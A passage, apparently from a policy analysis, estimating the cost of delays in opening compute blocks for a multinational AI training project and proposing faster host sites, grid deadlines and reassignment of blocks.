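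The calculation also assumes that each block is useful as soon as it opens. If the project waited for all eight before it began training, the German block would hold up the other seven, and the loss would be at least $7.0 billion, or 8.8 percent. The project could avoid this wait by starting on the American blocks and adding the others as they opened. Google's team tested something similar with a 2-billion-parameter model, adding extra groups of chips for part of the run. With four times the usual number, training took 62 percent of the normal time, with no loss of quality. The team also combined two generations of chips in one run, which would be useful because a German block that opened 18 months late would probably have newer chips.

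Members could reduce the loss by choosing hosts that build faster. In the Carnegie model, opening a year late costs an American site $543 million, which makes it worth less than a site in Finland, Canada or India. So a site in any of those three countries must be worth within about 5 percent of an American one that opens on time, with power prices and taxes included. Putting four blocks there instead of in America would cost the project less than $2.2 billion in total. But Germany and South Korea would not get the investment they had asked for.

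A host can also speed up its own sites. If Britain, South Korea and Germany each halved their lag behind the United States, the half-and-half plan would lose about $1.5 billion instead of $2.6 billion. France has prepared 12 datacenter sites with land permits and found four near power stations that could connect almost immediately. The project could ask every would-be host for a similar site, write a grid connection date into the agreement, and give the block to another member if the host missed that date.
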